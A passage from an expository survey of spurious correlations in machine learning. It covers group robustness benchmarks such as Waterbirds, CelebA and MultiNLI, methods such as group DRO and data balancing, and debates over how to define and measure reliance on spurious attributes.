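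Small groups may remain vulnerable to label errors even when the training method allows for them. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such methods on small photographs, with a minority group making up 30% of the data. It measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration for the majority remained stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive even to low error rates.

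Sagawa and colleagues tested what happens when the annotations record the wrong attribute. They trained group DRO on CelebA with the "Wearing Lipstick" tag in place of "Male" and added four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). The five attributes and the hair label gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the "Male" tag and 37.8% for ERM. If blond men were the worst group each time, these accuracies correspond to 142, 156 and 68 correct predictions on the 180 blond men in the test set.

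So group DRO kept most of its advantage with imperfect groups. Lipstick is a good substitute for the "Male" tag because few men in CelebA wear it, so most blond men end up in groups of blond people without lipstick. The distractors mainly split these groups into smaller ones. Wu and colleagues found that people agree about oval faces hardly more often than chance, so the oval-face tag must have split the groups almost at random. But to choose lipstick, the developers had to know that gender was the problem, and they still needed the "Male" tag to measure the result.

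Errors in the test labels can also be hard to detect, because a model trained on similarly flawed labels may reproduce them. Wu and colleagues showed this by correcting CelebA's "mouth slightly open" tag across the whole dataset. Networks trained on the original tags scored about 94% on the original test tags but only 85–86% on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected tags reached about 95%.

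### Training with missing group labels

Annotating the attribute for every example is expensive, and people may not want to reveal their gender or race. A cheaper option is to annotate some of the examples and use a classifier to predict the rest. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) tried this on CelebA and measured a fairness gap between the groups (lower is better) instead of worst-group accuracy. With all the group labels, the gap was 12.4. With only 1% of them, it was 18.2 when the model trained on the annotated examples alone, 25.3 when the missing labels were filled in at random, and 10.0 when a classifier predicted them. In this test, the predicted labels were therefore at least as useful as the full annotations for reducing the gap, though accuracy was about one point lower.

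Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, deliberately avoid guessing anyone's group, because a guess could be wrong or reveal something the person wanted to hide. Their method, Worst-off DRO, prepares for the worst possible assignment instead. It repeats these steps:

1. Keep the known group labels fixed.
2. Spread the unlabelled examples over the groups in whatever way makes the weighted loss highest, while keeping each group's share of the data close to its estimated share.
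3. Give more weight to groups with a high loss, as group DRO does, and update the model.

If the true assignment is among those the method allows, the loss it minimises is at least as high as group DRO's loss would be with the true groups, so reducing it also limits the true worst-group loss. Without the limit on group shares in step 2, the method could put all the hardest examples in one group and train the model for a situation far worse than the real one.

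When the shares are unknown, Lokhande and colleagues estimate them from the labelled examples. This assumes the labels are missing completely at random, which would be false if members of one group were more likely to withhold the information. Even when the assumption holds, the estimates are imprecise for rare groups. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training data, so a random sample of 1,000 labelled photographs would contain eight or nine of them on average, and the estimate of their share could easily be off by a third.

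## Who decides that an attribute is spurious?

If Waterbirds tested models on landscapes instead of birds, the background would be the label and the bird would be the spurious attribute. The four groups would contain the same pictures, and group DRO could train on them unchanged. A classifier that used only the bird would label every picture of a waterbird "water" and every picture of a landbird "land". A typical error would be to label a bamboo forest "water" because there is a mallard in it. The classifier would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, as many as a classifier that used only the background would in the original task.

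A purely statistical definition can't distinguish the two tasks. *UNMASK* counts a label *y* and an attribute value *a* as spuriously correlated whenever P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*). By Bayes' rule, P(*y* | *a*) / P(*y*) equals P(*a* | *y*) / P(*a*), so the definition gives the same result in both directions. Waterbirds appear in 23% of all images but 85% of those with water backgrounds, and water backgrounds appear in 26% of all images but 95% of those with waterbirds. Both shares increase by a factor of about 3.7. The causal test doesn't distinguish the tasks either, because the bird and the background can each be changed without changing the other.

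Researchers have run such tasks in both directions. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) used photographs of celebrities' faces to build one training set of women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and another with the ages reversed. The networks had to learn gender and "unlearn" age in one experiment, and the reverse in the other. Ordinary networks trained on the first set recognised gender in 59.9% of the faces in the second, and unlearning age raised this to 68.0%. For age, unlearning gender raised accuracy from 54.3% to 65.3%. *EnD* (2021) repeated both tasks with the data split the same way.

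Hair colour has changed roles too. It is the label in the CelebA benchmark of Sagawa and colleagues, but *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) makes smiling the label and blond hair the spurious attribute, because gender links the two. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) makes gender the label and treats colours, objects and backgrounds as spurious. Sometimes the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* makes gender the spurious attribute for blond hair by simply using "another of the provided attribute labels".

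So the designation comes from the builders' view of the task, and they need a reason for it that the counts can't supply.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (*Big Data & Society*, 2026), Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang examined the reasons researchers give. They searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They kept 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a list of categories. They applied the list to the remaining 513 papers and found another 222 relevant ones, for a total of 287.

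| Ground | Which correlations a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Those that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Formal causal definition | Those that are causal | 12 (4%) |

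A paper can appear in several rows. The counts cover what researchers write to motivate their work, which may not be how they chose their attributes. Bell and Wang found that the second batch of papers fitted the categories from the first. This is some evidence that the categories cover the field, although coders who already have categories may be inclined to fit papers into them.

Each of the four grounds depends on a further decision. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so "generalisable" means little unless researchers specify the data to which a model should generalise, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. Bell and Wang illustrate relevance with an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a fish. Its label is "tench", and ImageNet has no category for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer probably considered the person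 relevant too. Appealing to human-likeness assumes that people see alike, but studies of visual perception have found substantial differences between societies. It also conflicts with the common aim of building systems that outperform people. Anyone who appeals to harm has to decide whether a model should represent the world as it is or as it could be.

### Where the grounds disagree

The next table applies the four grounds to the attributes in the four benchmarks. The entries are judgements, and a reader may dispute some of them.

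| Attribute | Generalisability | Relevance | Human-likeness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (Waterbirds) | Spurious if the mix of habitats changes | Spurious if the question is about the bird alone | Not spurious, since birdwatchers use habitat | Little concern |
| Gender (CelebA) | Spurious if hair fashions differ | Spurious | Spurious, since people can look at the hair | A fairness concern |
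| Negation (MultiNLI) | Spurious outside crowd-written text | Not spurious, since negation carries meaning | Not spurious if the model also reads the rest | Little concern |
| Identity mentions (CivilComments) | Possibly not spurious | Spurious | Spurious if people judge the whole comment | A serious concern |

A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake has good reason to think of ducks before thrushes. If a picture is too blurred to show anything but water, "waterbird" is the best guess. Someone who will photograph birds only at the same lakes and forests loses accuracy by ignoring the background. The background is spurious for someone who wants to know what the bird looks like, or who expects the habitats to change.

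For CelebA, harm is the most obvious reason to call gender spurious, because gender is a protected attribute in many settings. But Bell and Wang think the correlation between gender and hair color is unlikely to cause significant representational harm, meaning harm from how a system portrays a group. Few people would be harmed if a program misclassified them as dark-haired. The fairness argument is stronger if CelebA stands in for tasks where mistakes do more harm, and CelebA's value then depends on how closely it resembles those tasks.

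In CivilComments, a correlation can generalise well and still cause harm. Many minority groups receive a large share of online abuse, which Bell and Wang describe as a stable fact. A model that treats the mention of such a group as a sign of abuse might therefore stay accurate on average for years, but it would also flag harmless comments by and about the people it is supposed to protect.

The right score depends on why an attribute is called spurious. Worst-group accuracy suits a concern about changes in the mix of groups. It is less suited to a concern about flagging harmless comments, because it also covers toxic ones. For the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, the worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, so the score reflects abuse the model missed rather than harmless comments it flagged. A moderator worried about deleting harmless comments would learn more from accuracy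 on the eight non-toxic groups.

### Asking other people to decide

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers classify features. They took 232 ImageNet categories and, for each, the five internal features that contributed most to a network's prediction of that category. For every feature, five workers saw the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the important regions in red. The workers decided whether the red region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious. By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 categories had at least one.

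The workers' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without legs is still recognisably a dog. The final version asked what belongs to the object, which made limbs a core feature. Its instructions gave "water in the background of albatross" as an example of background, so the researchers had already decided that water is spurious for a waterbird, as Waterbirds assumes, before any worker saw a picture. Workers could identify where a feature was, but the researchers supplied the rule that backgrounds are spurious.

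Another definition gives different results. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of ImageNet classifiers, acknowledges that "a proper definition of spurious features is difficult" and focuses on features that can make a classifier predict a class on their own. For example, bird feeders often appear with hummingbirds. The paper counts the feeder as a harmful feature if a network predicts "hummingbird" for a picture that contains only the feeder. Waterbirds can't test for this because it has no pictures of lakes without birds.

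### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Calling every simple correlation spurious avoids having to choose among them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Competency Problems*, for tasks that test language understanding. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, P(*y* | word) must be 50% for every word.

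Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals a positive review, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also occur in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic remark. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word and doesn't show whether a machine understands them. They apply the same reasoning to "not" in natural language inference.

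They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a writer starts from a perfectly balanced supply of sentences but rejects a negative sentence containing "amazing" with probability *r*, and draws another. Among the remaining sentences with "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − *r*), which is 50% when *r* is 0 and 67% when *r* is one half. Collecting more sentences in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

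Gardner and colleagues tested whether each of about 28,000 words in SNLI appeared with any label more often than the expected one third of the time, with a strict correction for the number of tests. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artefact, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A very large number of words exceeded the threshold. "For" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to "neutral". By this standard, the four negation words in the MultiNLI benchmark are a tiny fraction of the words that could count as artefacts.

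Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these correlations don't all have the same status. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

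He then works out when every word would be uninformative in a small artificial language. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose reviewers use negation in 10% of both positive and negative sentences. A positive sentence then has a positive adjective 90% of the time ("was delicious") and a negated negative one 10% of the time ("wasn't disappointing"). Negative sentences show the reverse pattern. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, 90% of sentences with a positive adjective are positive. The adjectives and the negation both become uninformative only if reviewers negate exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. People don't write this way, and that isn't a bias in any ordinary sense. Even in the balanced language, changing the adjective to its opposite or removing the negation would reverse the meaning.

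Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten robustness requires knowledge of the subject. Neither statistical balance nor causal invariance distinguishes negation from adjectives, so singling out negation "requires additional justification". He suggests one might prefer features that directly inform only a few tasks. "Delicious" bears on sentiment in particular, whereas "not" can affect the answer to almost any question about a sentence. Sagawa and colleagues had a more practical reason for singling out negation, which was that the correlation came from crowdsourcing.

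*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) makes a different objection. If a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears equally often with both labels. But a model can memorise the pairs, and will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". By Gardner and colleagues' logic, word pairs should be balanced as well, then triples, and so on. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn.

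Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model without such defaults would avoid some mistakes about unwanted gifts but would understand ordinary stories less well.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort film reviews, but call it a distraction if the goal is to test understanding. Their criterion makes sense as a requirement for such a test, but it is too broad as a general definition of "spurious". It gives a benchmark's builders no reason to prefer "never" to "for", though they would still have to choose between them.

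### When the choice is justified

The choice of which attributes to call spurious can depend on purpose and still be a good one. If a wildlife agency knows it will move its cameras from lakeshores to forests, it has a factual reason to treat the background as unreliable. Others can check that reason against the agency's plans and, later, its pictures.

A legal or ethical duty can justify calling an attribute spurious even when its correlation with the label is stable. Bell and Wang recall a recruitment tool at Amazon that learned from résumés submitted mostly by men and ranked women lower. Evidence that the pattern would keep predicting the company's hiring decisions would not have been a defence. An employer with a duty to treat applicants equally can name gender as an attribute the model should not use, without predicting what future data will look like.

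Developers who don't name a spurious attribute are also making a choice. By training for average accuracy, they accept every correlation in the data that raises it, and they leave critics no stated assumption to dispute. If they name an attribute, critics can raise objections like those in the debate about negation, and can also test the choice with experiments.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) ran such an experiment in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They trained one model by ERM and another with more weight on rare groups, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group. The logarithm of the ratio, *K*, is positive if the reweighted model does better. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting by negation did not help. They also built a control dataset of animals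 and plants in which the named attribute was the continent, Asia or Europe. Models could hardly detect the continent from the pictures, and *K* was only 0.22.

This shows whether the named attribute makes the task harder for a particular model, but not whether the model should ignore it. It also matters when choosing a training method from published scores. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and they advise practitioners to consult the benchmark whose *K* is closest to that of their own problem. Practitioners must name a spurious attribute in their own data before they can calculate *K*.

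### What a benchmark should document

For others to check the choice of attribute, the builders would need to record at least the following:

- **The question and its users.** "What kind of bird does this picture show?" and "What kind of bird is most likely here?" allow different evidence.
- **The ground for the choice.** Sagawa and colleagues introduce gender in CelebA by noting that models can learn associations with demographic information such as gender and ethnicity. That reason would apply equally to age, for which CelebA has the tag "Young".
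- **The data in which the correlation should change.** For MultiNLI, this could be a count of the four negation words under each label in sentence pairs that crowd workers did not write.
- **The people who chose, and the alternatives they rejected.** CelebA offers 39 other tags for every label. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define such tests.
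- **The permitted uses of the attribute.** The builders of a bird benchmark might allow a model to consult the habitat when the bird is blurred, or forbid it altogether. Worst-group accuracy can't check whether a model follows the second rule.

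## Does a low worst-group score show that a model relies on the attribute?

A low worst-group score does not by itself show that a model relies on the attribute. A model may misclassify waterbirds in forests because it relies on the forest background, or because it is bad at recognising waterbirds against any background. Worst-group accuracy can be the same in both cases.

### Two models with the same score

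Suppose a tester takes 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, pastes each bird onto both a land and a water background, and gets these (invented) results from two models.

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97% | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 75% | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | 70% | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 98% | 70% |

Both models have a worst-group accuracy of 70%. Model B gives each bird the same answer on both backgrounds and misclassifies 30 of the waterbirds as landbirds. Model A correctly classifies 28 more waterbirds over water than over land, so the background must change its answer for at least 28 of them.

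With two labels, the group accuracies limit how often the answer can change. If a model is right on a share *s* of the birds on one background and a share *t* of the same birds on the other, the share of changed answers is at least |*s* − *t*| and at most (1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*). The upper limit holds because a changed answer is wrong on one of the two backgrounds, so there can't be more changes than mistakes. Model A changes its answer for between 28% and 32% of the waterbirds. For Model B the limits are 0% and 60%, so the group accuracies alone don't rule out that it relies on the background, and the tester has to compare its two answers for each bird.

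The limits also apply approximately to the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues trained on Waterbirds. The test groups contain different birds, but backgrounds were assigned at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Accuracies of 96.3% and 72.6% on waterbirds imply that the background changes the network's answer for roughly 24% to 31% of them. For landbirds the range is 26% to 27%. The group accuracies on this benchmark are therefore good evidence that the network relies on the background, but that evidence comes from the gap between two groups with the same label, not from the lowest score. It also depends on the random assignment of backgrounds, so a gap between blond women and blond men in CelebA is much weaker evidence.

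### Rare labels, rare attribute values and hard examples

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, presented SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They distinguish four basic ways in which the mix of groups can differ between training and test:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training, but not in the test.
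- *Class imbalance*: some labels are much rarer than others in training, but not in the test.
- *Attribute generalisation*: some values of the attribute never occur in training but do occur in the test.

Only a spurious correlation gives the model a shortcut, but all four can lower the worst group's score. Suppose 1% of waterbird pictures and 1% of landbird pictures were taken at night. Darkness doesn't help predict the label, but a model that has seen few night pictures will probably misclassify them more often. Its prediction for the same bird may even change between day and night, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute to predict the label.

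The direction of a model's mistakes can help show whether it relies on the attribute. A model that treats water as a sign of waterbirds will misclassify more landbirds as waterbirds when the background is water, whereas unfamiliar darkness could cause mistakes in both directions. *UNMASK* uses this principle to screen for reliance. For a cue associated with one label, it takes the training examples that contain the cue but have a different label, and measures how often the model predicts the associated label. It then uses a one-sided significance test to compare that rate with the rate when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass go on to a further test with edited texts. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassifies 26.7% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 0.7% of landbirds on land. A rare label can't explain this difference because both groups have the same label.

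More than one cause can act on the same picture. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a label *y* into three factors, where *c* stands for the features that really belong to the label (such as the hair itself) and *a* for the attribute:

P(*y* | *c*, *a*) = [P(*c* | *y*) / P(*c*)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *c*) / P(*a* | *c*)] × P(*y*)

Without the photograph, the odds that someone in the CelebA training set is blond are 0.175 to 1. Hair that is ten times as common among blond people as among others, as in the earlier example, multiplies these odds by 10. If the person is a man, gender multiplies them by 0.118. This gives odds of 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 17%, so the model answers "not blond". The rarity of the label has divided the odds by 5.7, and gender by 8.4.

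Removing either influence would change the answer. Without the gender factor, the probability of "blond" would be 64%. If the labels were equally common but gender still counted, it would be 54% for this man and 95% for a woman with the same hair. So balancing the labels can correct the answer for this man, and raise worst-group accuracy, while the model relies on gender as much as before.

A low worst-group score can have two further causes outside the taxonomy. Mislabelled examples, such as songbirds labelled as waterbirds, lower the score of a model that classifies them correctly. A group may also be harder for any model, as entailments with a double negation probably are in MultiNLI.

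The accuracy of a model whose inputs lack the attribute gives some idea of how hard the task is without it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes this comparison on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. With 500 training examples, an ERM model scored 69.0% on a test set where the correlation had changed, and a reference model limited to grey digits scored 82.0%. So 18 points of the ERM model's 31-point error remain even without colour. With 2,000 examples, the two models scored 90.0% and 93.0%. Much of the low score therefore came from having too little data, and more data also shrank the part that colour could explain. The comparison requires removing the attribute from the input, which is easy for a digit's colour but which nobody can do for gender in a photograph of a face.

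### What balancing the data recovers

If rarity causes a low score, a more even training set should raise it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They balanced either the labels or the groups, by discarding examples from the larger ones or sampling from the smaller ones more often. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

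| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Labels balanced by sampling | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Labels balanced by discarding | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

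On CivilComments, sampling by group gains 10.7 points over ERM, and sampling by label alone gains 6.2. On CelebA, the gains are 4.6 and 3.2 points. On both datasets, a method that never uses the attribute in training therefore achieves more than half of the improvement. On Waterbirds, where the labels are less uneven, sampling by label gains 0.6 points and sampling by group gains 2.1. The standard deviations over repeated runs reach 3.7 points, so the small differences mean little, but the pattern is consistent with a rare label being a large part of the problem on CelebA and CivilComments.

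Discarding examples until all groups are the same size leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, 56 from each group. This method gave the highest Waterbirds score in the table. Idrissi and colleagues suggested that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. They also asked whether the benchmarks are "expressing a real problem". The pretrained network accounts for at least part of the result, since Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from features that had never been trained on Waterbirds.

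MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of every other method. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the correlation there is too mild for a step as drastic as balancing the groups, since only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words. Cutting the groups to equal size would keep only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can give more weight to the groups where the model does poorly while still training on all the pairs.

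These results used carefully chosen stopping points. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. When they balanced the labels by sampling or by weighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training, until it was no better than with unbalanced labels. They attribute the collapse to overfitting. In CelebA, balanced sampling draws each blond person 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, so over a long run the network can memorise the 1,387 blond men. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

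Discarding examples by label had opposite effects on the two image datasets. In Waterbirds it cut the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, and the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which lowered worst-group accuracy. In CelebA the common label contains no small group. Discarding non-blond people raised the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improved. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against the method altogether, but LaBonte and colleagues found that its effect depends on whether the common label contains a small group. They also tried discarding only some of the common label and then sampling evenly from the rest, which beat the other label-balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

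So the same network, data and attribute can produce quite different scores depending on how long someone trains the network and how they balance the labels. LaBonte and colleagues also found that, even when the labels were balanced, the features of minority groups vary more along their main direction of variation than those of majority groups with the same label. They suggest this may be a source of the gaps between groups. None of these measurements shows whether a network that does badly late in training relies more on gender or just recognises unfamiliar blond men less well.

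### Evidence from 10,000 models

Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models for SubpopBench, measured the strength of each kind of shift in a dataset using two quantities from information theory. *Normalised mutual information* is 0 when the attribute and the label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. *Normalised entropy* is 1 when all values are equally common and falls towards 0 as one value accounts for more of the data. Applying their formulas to the training counts of the three main benchmarks gives these values.

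| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of attribute and label | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Entropy of the attribute | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Entropy of the label | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In MultiNLI, negation's rarity is far more pronounced than its correlation with contradiction, so SubpopBench lists the dataset under attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation. It lists Waterbirds as a mixture of spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, and CelebA as a mixture of spurious correlation and class imbalance.

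Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its dominant kind of shift to see what helps against each kind. They then balanced the training of either the last layer or the earlier layers, which produce the features. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

| Dominant shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
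| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helps against spurious correlations, and it helps even more when the main problem is a rare label. So a developer who sees the worst-group score jump after balancing still doesn't know which problem the model had.

CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, is an example. The label is whether the X-ray shows any abnormality, and the attributes are the patient's race and gender. SubpopBench lists class imbalance and attribute imbalance for it, but no spurious correlation. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%, as low as the scores reported in 2019 when CelebA was introduced as a problem. Sampling the labels evenly, with no information about race or gender, raised it to 74.3%. Reliance on race could still explain part of the original low score, as the arithmetic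 on blond men shows, but most of it can be explained without such reliance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods make progress only on spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they base this mainly on runs in which no method had attribute labels. In those runs, none of the 16 alternatives in their main table beat ERM on MultiNLI by more than 0.4 points. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO with attribute labels gained more than 10 points on the same dataset, so existing methods can make progress on attribute imbalance too.

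The score for blond men is the share of them that the model calls blond. It does not measure *precision*, the share of people the model calls blond who really are. The same project found that on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. One would expect this if some methods raise the score partly by predicting the rare label more readily.

### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

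If group benchmarks all measured reliance on a spurious attribute, the same training methods should do well on most of them. Using published SubpopBench results, Bell and colleagues found that methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

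That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. NICO++ has 60 labels and six contexts, so it has 360 groups, with an average of about 49 test pictures each. At 35% accuracy, sampling error gives a standard deviation of about 7 points for a group of that size, while the spread between methods is 5.8 points. The ranking also depends on the information the methods receive. In the SubpopBench table without attribute labels, DFR scores highest on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%).

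Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. **ERM failure.** A model trained by ERM should do much better on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different training methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

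Testing the third requirement takes a definition of "similar", which is the purpose of their statistic *K*. It compares the likelihood of the correct labels in the worst test group under two models, one trained by ERM and one trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group:

*K* = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model) ]

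If the reweighted model gives the right label for a single picture a probability of 60% and the ERM model gives it 20%, the natural log of the ratio is about 1.1. Bell and colleagues interpret a high *K* as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task harder.

For each benchmark, they then looked at how agreement with the other benchmarks changes as the difference in *K* grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply agreement falls, so a higher number is better. "Animals and plants" is the control dataset whose attribute is Asia or Europe.

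| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI meets the first two requirements and fails the third. ImageNetBG fails all three. It consists of ImageNet pictures from nine broad categories and is meant to test reliance on backgrounds. The version in SubpopBench has no attribute labels, so the methods use the nine categories instead. Its even results are therefore little evidence of whether networks rely on the backgrounds.

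The control dataset matters most for the question of reliance, because its group accuracies were uneven although the attribute was hardly available to rely on. The accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which Bell and colleagues count as meeting the first requirement. But a simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features couldn't tell Asia from Europe better than chance. The accuracies may differ because the dataset has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, which make one label more than three times as common as the other.

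### How far *K* can be trusted

In several tests, *K* behaved as a measure of a shortcut's influence should. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. It fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, which makes the shortcut harder to use, and rose when they put the noise on the birds. Neither kind of noise changes mutual information, because the labels and attributes stay the same. This is also why CelebA can have much lower mutual information than Waterbirds but a higher *K*.

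However, *K* needs attribute labels both to weight the training examples and to find the worst group. When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels, *K* became less able to detect the correlation.

A rare label can also raise *K*, since weighting examples by group gives the labels equal weight too. The animals and plants give a rough limit on this effect for Waterbirds. They have the same group sizes but a nearly unreadable attribute, and their *K* is 0.22, so the uneven labels probably account for little of Waterbirds' 1.32. CelebA and CheXpert have no such control. Benchmarks with different main problems can also have similar values of *K*. CheXpert's is almost the same as Waterbirds', although balancing CheXpert's labels repairs most of the damage and SubpopBench finds no spurious correlation in it.

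The conclusion about MultiNLI rests on a doubtful comparison. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they say that *K* values from the two can't be compared, so CelebA's 2.39 can't be set against MultiNLI's −0.15. The only other text benchmark in their set is CivilComments, and one comparison can't show how agreement changes with distance. Reweighting didn't help MultiNLI's worst group, but group DRO reached 75.6% on that group in their own runs, the best result of any method, so training could reduce the weakness.

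Benchmarks can agree for reasons other than measuring the same reliance. Two benchmarks that each have a rare label will both favour methods that predict that label more often, and two that use the same pretrained network will both favour methods that suit its features. Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and identical group sizes. The two have the same *K*, which shows that the statistic is stable, but benchmarks this similar would agree whatever they measured.

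*K* has had modest success as a guide for choosing a method. Bell and colleagues treated each of eight datasets as a new problem and picked the method that was best on the benchmark with the nearest *K*. On six datasets, the chosen method did better than group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. For example, it gained 0.2 points on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds (where the nearest benchmark was Citybirds). It did 0.9 points worse on Citybirds and 3.6 points worse on MetaShift.

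### When a test rewards the shortcut

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a good score that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. It arises mostly in *domain generalisation*, where researchers train a model on data from some sources, or domains, and test it on another, usually without dividing the examples by attribute. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven such datasets in the DomainBed test suite, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of them. This was puzzling because ERM has no protection against shortcuts.

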